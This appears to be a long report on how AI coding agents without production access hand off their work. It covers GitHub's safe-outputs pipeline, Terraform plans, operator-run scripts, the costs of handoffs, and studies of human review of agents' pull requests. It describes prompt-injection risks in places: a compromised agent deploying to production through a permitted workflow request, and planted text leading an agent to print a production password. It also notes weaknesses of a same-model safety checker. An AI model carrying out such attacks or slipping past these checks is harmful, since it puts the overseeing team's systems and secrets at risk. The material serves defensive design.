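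3. When the patch is ready, the agent calls a tool named `create_pull_request` with a title and a description. The tool checks the form of the request, adds it to a file and returns "success". No pull request exists yet.
4. The agent stops, and its job uploads the requests and the patch to GitHub's storage.
5. A separate job gives these files and the original instructions to a second model, which looks for leaked secrets, malicious code and breaches of policy. This job can't write to the repository either. By default, if it finds a threat, the run ends there.
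6. Another job checks the number of requests, cleans up their text, removes links to unapproved websites if the team has set a list, and confirms that the agent may write to the repository it named.
7. The same job opens the pull request, as a draft unless the team has chosen otherwise. It has write permission, but only for the kinds of output on the programmer's list.

GitHub's *Security Architecture* concludes that even a fully compromised agent can't directly modify the repository, but it can still ask for something harmful. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) sets the default limit at one pull request per run. If the limit is three and an agent asks for five, the job rejects all five. The limit applies to each run separately, so 50 runs could open 50 pull requests at the default limit. A team can also protect certain files, so that a patch that touches them becomes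 an issue for a person to look at. It can also preview everything an agent would do without making any changes.

The second model is a weaker safeguard than the fixed rules. By default it is the same kind of model as the agent, with a different prompt, so it may overlook the same things. GitHub lets teams add conventional security scanners to this step. Teams can also choose a milder setting that opens a suspicious pull request with a prominent warning. In that mode, the job blocks other requests, such as a merge, because nobody could review them first.

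These steps check for output that is malicious, excessive or in the wrong place, but none of them establishes that the patch stops the double charges. GitHub acknowledges that an agent can still produce plausible but inappropriate content within its limits. CI and the reviewer have to catch ordinary mistakes, as they would with any other pull request.

Much also depends on which requests the programmer puts on the list. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* includes a request that starts another workflow, and one example deploys an application to either a test system or production. An agent with that request on its list could deploy its own work to production without holding production credentials. To prevent this, the team would have to remove production from the options or require a person's approval in the deployment workflow.

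### What the agent gives up

Because all writes wait until the end of a run, an agent can't use the result of its own write within the same run. The software consultancy SSW gives the example of an agent that has to file issues about outdated documentation, then open pull requests that fix the pages and link to the issues. This fails because the issues don't exist yet when the agent writes the pull requests, so they have no numbers to link to. SSW's solution is to use one workflow to file the issues and another to fix the pages.

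GitHub has since made the simplest cases easier by letting the agent invent a temporary name for an issue, which the later job replaces with the real number. A temporary name doesn't help when the agent needs information that doesn't exist yet. If the double-charge patch breaks an old test that only CI runs, the agent has already stopped by the time the test fails. A new run has to start, read the failure and work out the situation again. The agent can leave notes for that run in a comment on the pull request, but each note is limited to 16 kilobytes.

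The agent does get some feedback before it stops. If a comment is too long or mentions too many people, the tool returns an error, and the agent can correct the comment. The agent can also report that it lacks some data, and GitHub can turn that report into an issue. The double-charge agent might use this to ask how long the payment service usually takes to respond. Somebody with read access would look up the figure and start another run.

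The delay matters little when a task ends with a single write, but it matters more when each write determines the next step. Pushing a branch through a proxy suits tasks of the second kind better, because the agent keeps working after the push. However, nothing outside the sandbox checks the content before it reaches the shared repository.

### Automatic merging and gradual release

A team can also replace the reviewer with a program that merges any change that passes CI and meets fixed rules. Another program then deploys the change. Spotify has long handled most of its automated maintenance this way. GitHub lists merging among the requests an agent can make, so a team could build the same arrangement there. No person then has to act before the agent's work reaches production, although the agent still can't log in to any live system.

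Gradual release limits the damage from a bad change. The new code goes to the live servers behind a switch, and the team turns it on for 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone, if nothing goes wrong. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, shows that its DevOps Agent can examine a release and recommend such a switch for risky changes. In its example, the release changes how three services authorise payments and includes no way to undo this.

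The rarer a fault is, the longer a small release takes to show whether a patch fixes it. Suppose the shop takes 50,000 orders a day and charges one customer in 5,000 twice, or ten a day. If the patch is on for 1% of orders, a useless patch would let through only about one duplicate among those orders every ten days, so a day without duplicates is very weak evidence that the patch works. If it is on for half of the orders, a useless patch would let through about five a day, so a day without duplicates would be strong evidence. The 1% stage is still useful because it would quickly show a worse problem, such as every payment failing.

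A dependency update with good tests is a reasonable candidate for automatic merging, but a change to how a shop charges its customers is not, because a mistake there costs people money before anyone can detect it by measurement.

### The changed setting: a plan that a person applies

Many companies describe their servers and settings in text files and use a program such as HashiCorp's Terraform to make the live systems match. The double-charge agent can change 5 to 30 in one of these files and open an ordinary pull request. But the edited file doesn't show what will happen to the live systems.

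Terraform works that out in a separate step by generating a plan, which lists every difference between the files and the live systems. HashiCorp's *Running Terraform in automation* recommends that a team save the plan, have a person review it, and then apply exactly that plan. Suppose an engineer gave the payment server more memory by hand during last week's outage and never updated the file. The plan will then include both the new waiting time and a return to the old amount of memory. The memory change doesn't appear in the agent's one-line pull request, and an agent without access to production couldn't have known about it.

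A program outside the sandbox has to generate the plan, because this requires read access to the live systems. HashiCorp notes that this program can use read-only credentials, with separate credentials for applying the plan, as long as both belong to the same account. The saved plan contains a full copy of the configuration, its variables and the recorded state of the live systems, any of which may be sensitive. If the agent needs to see the result, the team should send it a short description of the changes and keep the plan file outside the sandbox.

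Many teams also generate a throwaway plan for each pull request, to help the reviewer. HashiCorp warns that if the job that generates the plan receives secrets, anyone who can submit a pull request can discover them. A confined agent can submit pull requests, so planted text could mislead it into adding a line that prints a production password. The planning job would then run that line with the password available. It is safer for a person to read the agent's changes before the job starts.

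Plans also go out of date. Once a team applies one plan, any others for the same systems become invalid, so HashiCorp recommends keeping only one outstanding at a time. An agent can write ten settings changes in a few minutes, but if each has its own plan, people will have to approve and apply them one after another. In HashiCorp's cloud service, a plan generated for preview from the command line can't be applied. The real run calculates a new plan, and if the live systems have changed since the preview, the new plan may include changes nobody has reviewed.

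HashiCorp's *HCP Terraform is the control plane for AI-driven infrastructure* describes a set-up in which an agent writes to its own branch and never holds cloud credentials. A person approves the merge, and an automatic policy check runs on the plan before it is applied. The shop could, for instance, have a policy that rejects any waiting time over 60 seconds. The service obtains temporary credentials for each run and revokes them afterwards. HashiCorp sells this service, but its argument for an independent check is sound, because an agent that has misunderstood the task can pass all of its own checks.

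### The script: a job that an operator runs

The refund script needs two separate decisions, one to accept the code and one to run it on real records, because merging and deploying the script doesn't change any records.

The billing company Polar describes its procedure for running one-off scripts in *Run One-Off Jobs*. An operator starts the script from the command line, in a fresh container with the same software and settings as one of Polar's live services. The operator does a dry run first. Most of Polar's scripts only show what they would change unless the operator adds the option `--execute`.

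For the double charges, the dry run might list 412 orders with two equal charges. The operator sees that nine of them belong to customers who chose to pay in two equal instalments. The agent's made-up records had no such orders, so its script would have refunded nine legitimate payments. The operator tells the agent about instalments without passing on any names, the agent adds a condition and a test, and the new version goes through review. If the company only runs scripts that are part of the deployed software, the new version also needs a full release.

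A support engineer may refund some of the customers by hand before the real run, so the script should check each order again just before queuing its refund. If the check also counts refunds already in the queue, it prevents duplicate refunds when the script stops halfway and the operator restarts it.

Running such scripts by hand doesn't scale well. Fullscript's *Scaling Shopify's maintenance tasks, part 1* explains that the health-care software company used to need someone with enough privilege to run each script on a particular live machine. Those people became a bottleneck, and their access was a security risk. The output was hard to find, and someone had to watch the scripts that ran for hours. Fullscript then built a web interface on top of an open-source Shopify tool. Fullscript's *Scaling Shopify's maintenance tasks, part 3* reports that every run now leaves a searchable log with the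 operator's name, and that failures appear in Slack within seconds. Such a log also makes it easier to send an error back to a confined agent, once someone has removed any customer data.

### Written repair instructions

Sometimes an agent's most useful output is a set of instructions. During an outage, an engineer may need to know which service to restart and how to tell whether the restart worked. AWS DevOps Agent, which can read a company's live systems, writes such instructions after an investigation. AWS says the instructions cover which actions to take, how to confirm that those actions succeeded and how to reverse them. The agent also writes a version for other agents.

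AWS shows how to connect this version to a coding agent. When the investigating agent finishes its analysis, a program passes the findings to Kiro, AWS's coding agent, which changes the code and opens a pull request. A person's approval then triggers the deployment. The coding agent doesn't need its own read access to production here, because the investigating agent has already examined it. The approval is the only step that involves a person, and a reviewer who treats it as a routine code review may not realise that it deploys the change.

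AWS has since reduced the need for a person to carry out the instructions. Takayama (2026) reports in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)* that DevOps Agent gained write permissions on 25 August 2026, with a role that limits what it may do. According to AWS's current description, the agent proposes the exact operation, the system it will affect and the steps to undo it, and runs nothing until a person approves.

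### Releasing the three parts of the repair

The double-charge agent should also write instructions, because the order of the three parts matters. The setting can go first, since it reduces new duplicates immediately. The patch goes second and the script last, because the script would have to be run again for any duplicates that appeared after it ran.

| Output | Where it waits | Who acts | Evidence the agent should attach |
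|---|---|---|---|
| Changed setting | In a pull request, then as a saved plan | An infrastructure engineer reads the plan and applies it | The log lines that show late answers, the single change that the plan should contain, and the old value in case someone has to restore it |
| Code patch | In a draft pull request | A programmer reviews and merges it, and the normal release process deploys it | A test that produces two charges without the patch and one with it, and a link to the CI run |
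| Refund script | In a pull request, then in the deployed software until someone runs it | An operator does the dry run, checks the list and starts the real run | Results on made-up records, a test showing that a second run changes nothing, and a query that counts the remaining duplicates |

Evidence is most useful when the reviewer can reproduce it. A link to a CI run is better than a sentence saying that the tests passed, and a test that fails on the old code shows that the agent found a real fault. The agent should also list what it couldn't check. The biggest gap here is that the agent tested the patch against a mock payment service, which it wrote to recognise a repeated reference number. If the real service ignores the number, the patch will pass every test and customers will still pay twice. A programmer with an account on the payment service's test system can check this in a few minutes,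 before anyone merges the patch.

The agent can't see how busy the shop's servers are either, and a longer wait keeps each connection open longer. With a five-second limit, 20 stalled payments a second hold open 100 connections. With a 30-second limit, they could hold open 600. If the servers allow only 500, a slowdown at the payment service could take the whole shop offline. Before applying the plan, the engineer should check how many connections the servers allow and choose a shorter wait if that number is too low.

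## How can the cost of a handoff be calculated?

In the double-charge repair, an engineer checks a plan, a programmer reviews a patch and an operator goes through a dry run. Each handoff takes a person's time, and some also leave the agent waiting for an answer. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) provides an economic model that can be used to calculate part of this cost. The model treats production as a series of steps that must all be completed, and calculates which ones a company should give to AI to minimize its workers' time.

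### Checking every step, or only the last

In the model, a person can do a step by hand or prompt an AI and check its output, trying again until it is right. If each round of prompting and checking takes time t and succeeds with probability q, the person needs 1/q attempts on average, so the step takes an average of t/q. For example, if each round takes four minutes and succeeds half the time, the step takes eight minutes on average.

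The AI can also do several steps in a row while the person checks only the last result, which Demirer and colleagues call a chain. Each attempt takes only the last step's t, but it succeeds only if every step does. If the steps fail independently, the chance of success is the product of all the q's, so the chain's cost is the last step's t divided by that product.

The paper's main example has three abstract steps. To make them concrete, suppose a company has to convert old customer records to a new format and the times are in minutes.

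| Step | By hand | One round of prompting and checking | Chance of success | Average cost with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the conversion script | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Write rules for odd records | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| Convert a sample of records | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

When each step is considered separately, the script and the rules take the person less time by hand, and the sample takes less time with AI. Dividing the work this way takes 25 + 6 + 4.4 = 35.4 minutes of the person's time. If the AI does all three steps and the person checks only the converted sample, the person spends 4 / (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9) = 15.6 minutes. About three attempts in four fail, but the person spends only four minutes on each failure.

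The AI is bad at writing the rules, and a chain of just the rules and the sample would add 10.4 minutes of retries to save six minutes of work. But if the person writes the rules, the chain breaks, and someone has to spend at least 25 minutes writing or checking the script separately. Giving the AI both the script and the rules adds 11.2 minutes of retries and saves 31 minutes of work by hand. It is therefore worth giving the AI a step it does badly if that step connects a time-consuming step to one that is easy to check.

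### What a boundary does to a chain

Demirer and colleagues don't discuss confined agents, so applying their formulas to confinement is an inference. If part of the work needs production, someone has to do that part by hand or check the agent's work before it goes further. The next table shows the cheapest arrangement the model allows in each case. The last column assumes a better agent that gets the rules right 90% of the time.

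| What production access requires | Cost in minutes | Cost with the better agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so the agent does all three steps | 15.6 | 5.2 |
| A person checks the rules before the agent converts the sample | 16.7 | 8.5 |
| A person converts the sample, because it has to contain real records | 20.3 | 12.1 |
| A person writes the rules, after looking at real records | 35.4 | 35.4 |

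The extra check adds about a minute with the original agent, while a manual step in the middle adds almost 20. Every boundary adds more time with the better agent, because it interrupts a chain that would otherwise need very little human time. A company that lost little time to confinement with an older agent may lose more with a newer one, at least by this measure.

The 35.4 minutes may be avoidable, because it arises from the model's requirement that the script be checked before the person takes over. Suppose the person instead looks at the real records, writes the rules without reviewing the script, lets the agent continue, and checks only the sample at the end. Even if every failure means rewriting the rules, the person spends an average of (6 + 4) / (0.95 × 0.9) = 11.7 minutes, less than with the original agent working without a boundary. So a person who answers an agent's question shouldn't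 automatically review its unfinished work too, provided somebody reviews the result before it reaches production.

The order of the steps also affects the total time. In another of the paper's examples, AI does two steps fairly well and two badly. If good and bad steps alternate, doing everything by hand is fastest, at 28 minutes. If the two good steps are adjacent, the AI can chain them, and the total falls to 24.2 minutes. By the same reasoning, a team should where possible group the steps that need production. An agent that gets one export at the start and hands over one script at the end can work without interruption between the two.

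Demirer and colleagues define hand-off cost as the time one worker spends passing work to another, for example explaining what has been done and why. Their "hand-off" is narrower than a handoff between an agent and a person. The cost depends on where the work changes hands, because a finished design is easier to pass on than a half-finished one. In one example, three specialists cost 9 units in wages if passing work on takes no time, and 18.5 if it does. In the second case, combining the first two jobs is slightly cheaper, at 18.

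Using a confined agent can also require time to brief someone, but only if the agent's user and the person with production access are different people. A programmer who looks up a log line for their own agent has nobody else to brief. If separation of duties requires an operator to run the script, the programmer has to spend time explaining it to the operator as well as checking the agent's work.

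### Why the number of round trips matters more

The worst boundary in the example adds about 20 minutes, once, with the original agent. An agent that keeps needing new information from production adds much more time. For example, each round trip might take 20 minutes of a person's attention to read the request, run a query, remove customer data and send the result. The agent might wait four hours for its answer because the person has other work. These figures are invented, and a team would need to replace them with its own measured response and review times.

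| Task | Round trips | Attention | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a bug from one log export | 1 | 20 minutes | 4 hours |
| Run a migration script that fails twice on real records | 3 | 1 hour | 12 hours |
| Tune a slow page with six measurements | 6 | 2 hours | 24 hours |

One round trip is a small overhead on a task that would take a programmer a day. Six round trips take two hours of attention and add 24 hours of delay, or three working days if people answer only during an eight-hour workday.

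Better testing in the sandbox reduces the number of trips. If a script works on the real records 30% of the time and every failure goes back to the agent, the script needs 3.3 trips on average, which take 67 minutes of attention and add 13 hours of delay. If testing on a masked copy first raises the success rate to 90%, the script needs 1.1 trips, with 22 minutes of attention and a little over four hours of delay. Testing on the copy therefore saves about 45 minutes of attention per script, which a team can compare with the work of maintaining the copy.

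An agent can also ask several questions at once. If each extra question adds five minutes, six questions in one request take 45 minutes of attention and cause four hours of delay. This doesn't work for performance tuning, where each measurement determines what to measure next.

Attention and delay also limit a team in different ways. If the person answers every request immediately, six round trips finish in two hours instead of a day but still take two hours of that person's attention. Ten agents can wait for answers at the same time, so the delays overlap, but ten tasks with six round trips each still need 20 hours of attention. A team with one urgent task should therefore shorten the wait, while a team with many agents should reduce the number of requests.

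### The upper limit on speed

Round trips are only part of the time between a request and a working feature. Suppose delivery takes ten days, four of which are spent on work that a confined agent can do, such as writing and testing code. The other six are spent deciding what to build, reviewing, releasing and waiting. Even if the agent finished its share instantly, those six days would remain, so delivery would be at most 10/6, or about 1.67, times as fast.

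Amdahl's law, which comes from parallel computing, gives the speedup of the whole process. If a share f of the time becomes s times as fast, the whole process becomes 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s) times as fast, and this speedup can never exceed 1 / (1 − f). With f at 40%, an agent that works ten times as fast as a person makes delivery 1.56 times as fast, which is close to the limit of 1.67. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) applies the formula to hardware design. If writing the design takes 20% of the time, doing it 20 times as fast makes the whole process only 1.235 times as fast.

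The same formula gives an upper limit on the benefit of access to production. If the instant agent needs six round trips that take one day in total, delivery takes seven days instead of six. Access that eliminated all six trips would make delivery about 1.17 times as fast (7/6), before counting the expected loss from harmful actions. The gain would be much larger for an outage, where waiting for answers could take up most of the time.

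*Between Spark and Silicon* also notes that real work isn't strictly sequential. People can review one change while an agent writes the next, so a team may deliver more features even if each one takes almost as long as before. But this works only as long as reviewers keep up, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a team's review capacity doesn't grow just because its agents produce more patches.

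GitHub data show a similar slowdown between writing and releasing code. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers and matched those who adopted AI tools with developers who had been similarly active a year earlier. Adopting the full range of tools, up to agents that work alone, raised commits (saved sets of code changes) by 180%, but raised the number of projects a developer worked on by only 50% and the number of releases by 30%.

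If commits measured the speed of coding and releases measured the speed of delivery, coding would take about 36% of delivery time by Amdahl's formula. This estimate is rough because developers with agents may also split their work into more commits. The study covers mainly public projects and doesn't separate agents without production access from those with it, so it can't show how much of the shortfall comes from a lack of access.

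### Does real AI use follow the chaining model?

Demirer and colleagues tested whether people use AI in the pattern their model predicts. They took task lists for 872 occupations from O*NET, a US government database, and labelled a task as done by AI if it appeared in a dataset of conversations with Anthropic's Claude. O*NET doesn't order the tasks, so they had a language model, GPT-5-mini, put them in a plausible order. They also used 525 business processes that practitioners had already put in order.

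- **Runs of AI steps:** AI-executed tasks came in runs of 1.45 on average in the occupations and 1.16 in the business processes. Both averages were higher than in random reshufflings, but most runs were still a single task.
- **Neighbouring steps:** A task was 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to be AI-executed if the task immediately before or after it was, when the researchers compared similar occupations or similar types of task.
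- **Scattered steps:** In the business processes, people used AI for fewer steps when the steps suited to AI were more scattered. The researchers found no clear effect in the occupations.

The generated task order is a weakness. A language model may put similar tasks next to each other, and AI may be good at all of them because they are similar, which would produce runs even if nobody chained any steps. When the researchers tested GPT-5-mini on processes with a known order, it put 70% of neighbouring pairs in the right order, compared with 50% by chance, and got the whole order right in 24% of cases. Ten other prompts gave similar results, but they could all share the same bias.

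The business processes don't have this problem, but their labels are poor. The researchers gave each step the label of the most similar O*NET task, and only 15% of steps had a close enough match. The researchers counted the rest as not done by AI, which left 4% of steps labelled as AI-executed.

The Claude conversations also don't show whether one person did neighbouring tasks in a single chain, or whether anyone checked the results. For about a third of the O*NET tasks that appeared in the data, every conversation had been filtered out, partly for privacy, and the researchers counted those tasks as manual. They describe their results as associations rather than causal effects. None of the tests measured how long people spent checking, so the results don't confirm the cost formulas. They also provide little evidence about coding agents that take hundreds of steps in a row.

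### When failures are linked

The formula t/q assumes that each attempt is independent of the others. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which agents tried the same tasks several times. In 83% of cases, an agent's attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if attempts were independent. An agent that has failed a task once is therefore likely to fail it again.

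In the extreme case, the three-step chain either always works on a given task or never does. The person tries it once, for four minutes, and 74% of the time has to fall back on the arrangement that takes 35.4 minutes. This averages about 30 minutes, so the chain saves five minutes instead of 20. The actual saving is probably between those two figures, because a person who sees what went wrong can change the prompt before retrying.

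The chance of success at a step can also fall as the chain gets longer. In four experiments with two open models, Zhao doubled the number of steps requested in an artificial task. Each time, accuracy on the same early steps fell, and longer lists in the prompt seemed to be the largest single cause. If this also happens in coding, estimates based on success rates measured one step at a time will underestimate the cost of a long chain.

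Errors that carry forward have the opposite effect on the formula. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to examine 95 failed runs by teams of agents, mostly on research questions. The typical fault occurred 18% of the way through the run. An early mistake can spoil many later steps, so failed steps are concentrated in fewer runs. Two steps that each succeed 90% of the time both succeed in 81% of runs if their failures are independent, but in 90% if they always fail together.

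In 72% of those failed runs, evidence of the mistake appeared before the end, but the agents usually didn't act on it. Some boundaries require a person to check the work halfway, and that person might have noticed the mistake. The model assigns little value to such a check because it counts the agent's running time as free, but stopping a bad run early can save hours of that time.

Researchers also disagree about how success changes with the length of a task. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) suggested that agents fail at a constant rate, so doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, for example from 80% to 64%. Ord later concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the rate probably falls during a task, which would make long tasks more likely to succeed than a constant rate predicts. But Zhao shows that the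 same data could come from a mixture of easy and hard tasks, even if the failure rate within each task stays constant or rises. To learn how reliable a long chain is, a team should therefore measure the whole chain.

### When checks take longer or miss errors

In the three-step example, the person needs 25 minutes to check the script directly, but the example assumes that four minutes with a converted sample will reveal any fault in it. Checking a result can be much faster than reading the code behind it, but a small sample may not contain the record that breaks the script. If a proper check of the sample took more than about nine minutes, the chain would take longer than the 35.4 minutes of doing each step separately.

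Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains could take longer to check, but argue that chaining would still save time if the extra checking for each added step took less time than the step would take on its own. That condition is too weak if the person has to repeat the extra checking on every attempt. In the example, three extra minutes of checking each for the script and the rules would raise the chain's time to 39 minutes, even though the two steps take 25 and 6 minutes on their own.

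Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, assumes the opposite, that people have to inspect at least a fixed share of the output, so twice as much output takes twice as long to check. For code, which assumption holds probably depends on the tests. A good automatic test can check a thousand converted records as easily as ten, but a reviewer who reads every line needs longer for a longer patch.

A check that misses errors can make a chain look more efficient than it is. Suppose the person catches 80% of the bad results in the three-step example. The average time falls from 15.6 to 9.9 minutes because the person accepts some bad results instead of trying again, but 37% of the accepted results are wrong. If the AI converts only the sample, and the person writes the script and the rules correctly, only 2% of the results accepted under the same check are wrong. A company that measured only time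 would prefer the chain and would discover its mistake only when the errors appeared in production.

How many errors a person catches depends partly on how much effort they put into checking. In the model in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), more thorough checks cost more and are more likely to find a mistake. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes research in which people engaged more with checking when it took less effort, or when the cost of an error was more obvious to them. So if an agent attaches a short test that reproduces the fault, the reviewer may both save time and catch more errors. Without such help, reviewers are likely to be increasingly tempted to skip checks. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of producing work with AI is falling faster than the cost of checking it, which gives companies a growing incentive to use unverified work.

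## What happens to agents' pull requests once people receive them?

In public projects on GitHub, the share of agents' merged pull requests that received no human review has fallen. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) report in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that it was more than half in mid-2025. By February 2026 it was about 12%, slightly below the steady 14% or so for pull requests written by people. This suggests that reviewers are not increasingly giving in to the temptation to skip checks.

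These figures come from 2,860 projects with at least ten stars (GitHub's bookmarks, a rough measure of popularity). Each project had at least one pull request from an agent and one from a person between May and November 2025. The agents included Codex, Copilot, Devin, Cursor, Claude Code and Google's Jules. The researchers identified agents' pull requests by account names, branch names and similar traces, so they probably counted some of the agents' work as human.

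Projects that merged work without review seem to have chosen which kinds of change to leave unreviewed. They merged 69% of agents' test changes without review, but only 41% of refactorings and 25% of bug fixes. For human work, the rate was between 8% and 14% for every kind of change.

### Who counts as a reviewer

In this study, a pull request counts as reviewed even if only the developer who started the agent looked at it. The table shows who took part in reviewing merged pull requests. The figure in its first row is higher than 12% because it covers the whole period and weights small and large projects equally.

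| Who took part | Agents' pull requests | Human pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the developer who started the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

About 65% of agents' pull requests had an independent review, compared with 48% of human ones, if the agent is considered the author and a review by the developer who started it counts as independent. If the agent is considered only a tool, that developer was checking their own work, and the agents' figure drops to 25%. Agarwal and colleagues consider both ways of counting defensible. A company that requires review by a second person should probably use the stricter one, because a developer who described the task badly may not notice that the agent has solved the wrong problem.

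### Why other studies find so little review

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, studied 33,596 agents' pull requests and found that humans had commented on only 16%. Another 23% had comments only from AI reviewers, and 61% had no recorded review. The two studies differ in almost every choice that could affect the result.

| | Agarwal and colleagues | Duma and colleagues |
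|---|---|---|
| Period | Mid-2025 to February 2026 | Probably the first seven months of 2025 |
| Projects | At least ten stars, with work from both agents and people | At least 100 stars |
| Pull requests | Merged ones only | All, merged or not |
| What counts as human review | Any human review, including by the developer who started the agent | A visible comment, so a silent approval doesn't count |
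| Agents' pull requests without it | Over 50%, falling to 12% | 84% |

The dates explain only part of the gap. Agarwal and colleagues also found that most of the early pull requests went unreviewed. But Duma and colleagues found no visible human participation in 69% of pull requests written by people either, while that rate was a steady 14% in the other study. Most of that difference must come from which projects were studied and what counted as a review.

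The choice of projects also affects the comparison between agents and people. In projects that had pull requests from both, people visibly took part in 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the human ones. In the remaining projects, the published counts imply that people took part in only about 10% of the agents' pull requests. Most agents' pull requests in this dataset therefore got no visible human review, but this doesn't show that maintainers (the people who run a project) ignored agents' work in particular.

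About a quarter of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% of those on people's pull requests. So some of what looks like review is the developer still directing the agent's work.

### Lighter reviews

The share of pull requests that get reviewed can rise without the reviews being thorough. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents, mostly Copilot, Devin, Codex and Cursor, between January and July 2025 in projects with at least 100 stars. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments per review fell by 22% from people's earliest reviews to their latest, and the reviewers whose approval rates rose most tended to cut their comments most.

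The pull requests hadn't become smaller, and approvals of human work in the same projects fell over the period. Yu and colleagues think reviewers had become used to approving agents' work as their workload grew. However, they didn't measure the code's quality. All four agents received updates during 2025, and if their code improved, reviewers had good reason to approve more of it and comment less.

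This result is compatible with that of Agarwal and colleagues, although they describe it as opposite to their own. One study counts the pull requests that anyone looks at, and the other measures how much a regular reviewer writes. The periods they cover also barely overlap.

### How long pull requests wait

Maintainers merge agents' pull requests faster than human ones, though the relative gap is closing. In the 2,860 projects, the median time to merge grew from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to between two and three hours in early 2026 for agents' pull requests, and from about five hours to eight for human ones. These medians cover only pull requests that were merged.

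In the group Yu and colleagues followed, regular reviewers took longer to respond as they gained experience. The median time from when a pull request was opened to when it was reviewed rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. The data don't show how much of that time reviewers spent reading.

A pull request can be merged quickly because the change is easy or because the check was careless, and the waiting time alone doesn't show which. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of both among fixes meant to make software faster. In one project, Codex replaced newly created random-number generators with a shared one. The change touched 16 files, but it was nearly the same small edit each time, and the developer merged it after eight minutes. In another, the owner took four minutes to merge a 19-line fix that was supposed to save a sound file's frequency data for reuse. The code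 never marks the saved data as belonging to that file, so in one of the two drawing modes the program still recalculates everything each time.

When people do discuss an agent's pull request, it may need more discussion than one written by a person. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. Agents can answer some review comments, but a person usually has to check the new version.

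### How many are merged

Published merge rates for agents range from about 30 to 90%, depending on the agent and the sample. The table compares three studies of closed pull requests, meaning those that someone merged or rejected:

- Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, covered 9,799 pull requests in projects with at least 500 stars, after removing those that only bots had reviewed.
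- Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, covered 9,428 in 489 Python projects with more than 100 stars, up to November 2025.
- Qi and colleagues covered 1,105 performance fixes in projects with more than 100 stars, up to October 2025.

| Agent | Peralta and colleagues | Mazloomzadeh and colleagues | Qi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
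| Codex | 71% | 90% | 73% |
| Claude Code | 61% | 76% | 73% |
| Cursor | 71% | 54% | 42% |
| Copilot | 59% | 69% | 50% |
| Devin | 54% | 38% | 30% |
| All agents | 63% | 77% | 57% |

The table is a poor guide to which agent writes the best code, because the agents differ in who decides whether to merge. Codex, Claude Code and Cursor open pull requests under the account of the developer using them. Of the performance fixes that were merged, 81 to 95% were merged by that same developer. Developers who have already seen the code and want it will naturally merge most of these pull requests. Copilot and Devin use their own accounts, so someone else has to decide.

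The same mechanism explains much of the gap between agents and people. Qi and colleagues compared 1,059 pull requests by agents, almost all by Devin, with 953 by people. The pull requests came from five projects between January and June 2025.

| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else reviewed or commented | 89% | 95% |
| Someone else approved | 35% | 53% |
| Merged, if approved | 95% | 96% |
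| Merged, if not approved | 12% | 61% |
| Merged overall | 41% | 80% |

People often merged their own pull requests without anyone's approval, which Devin could not do. If only merges by someone other than the author count, the rates are 39% for agents and 35% for people. A company that forbids developers to merge their own unapproved changes would therefore see a smaller gap than the one between 41% and 80%. The first row overstates human attention because many of the comments in one project came from an AI tool that posted under a maintainer's name.

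In the same project, crewAI, Devin proposed deleting two lines that duplicated some results in the prompt. Nobody approved the pull request, and Devin closed it after eight days without activity. Four weeks later, a developer proposed deleting the same two lines, got an approval in seven minutes and merged the change seven minutes after that.

### Why people reject them

Bad code accounts for only part of the rejections. Peralta and colleagues read 353 rejected pull requests by hand, along with their comments, test results and later commits. In 35.7%, they found evidence that the agent had failed, such as a broken test or a reviewer's remark that the change didn't work. Another 31.2% were closed for workflow reasons: someone had already made the change, a newer version had replaced it, nobody had responded, or the pull request was only a trial. The remaining 33.1% had no visible reason.

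The reasons for rejection varied by agent. Failures made up 48% of Codex's rejections and 24% of Devin's, while workflow reasons made up 17% of Codex's and 45% of Devin's. Devin closes its own pull requests if they get no response for a week, which adds to its rejections even if nobody has judged the code.

Workflow reasons combine changes that nobody wanted with a project's own habits, and these call for different remedies. The 480 rejected performance fixes in *Merged, Not Measured* allow a finer division, although 61% of them had no stated reason:

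- **Bad code:** In 8%, the change was wrong or made something worse.
- **Unwanted changes:** In about 17%, a maintainer doubted the benefit, disliked the design or preferred another change.
- **Habits and procedure:** In 9%, the pull request closed because nobody had acted on it.

A change can be good code and still be unwanted. In one project, Copilot postponed some slow imports until the program received its first INIT command, and reported that loading time had fallen from 170 milliseconds to 13. The maintainer replied that "there is always an INIT", so every session would still have to run those imports. A sandbox test could confirm the faster loading, but the agent also needed to know how people use the program, which the original request could have explained in a sentence.

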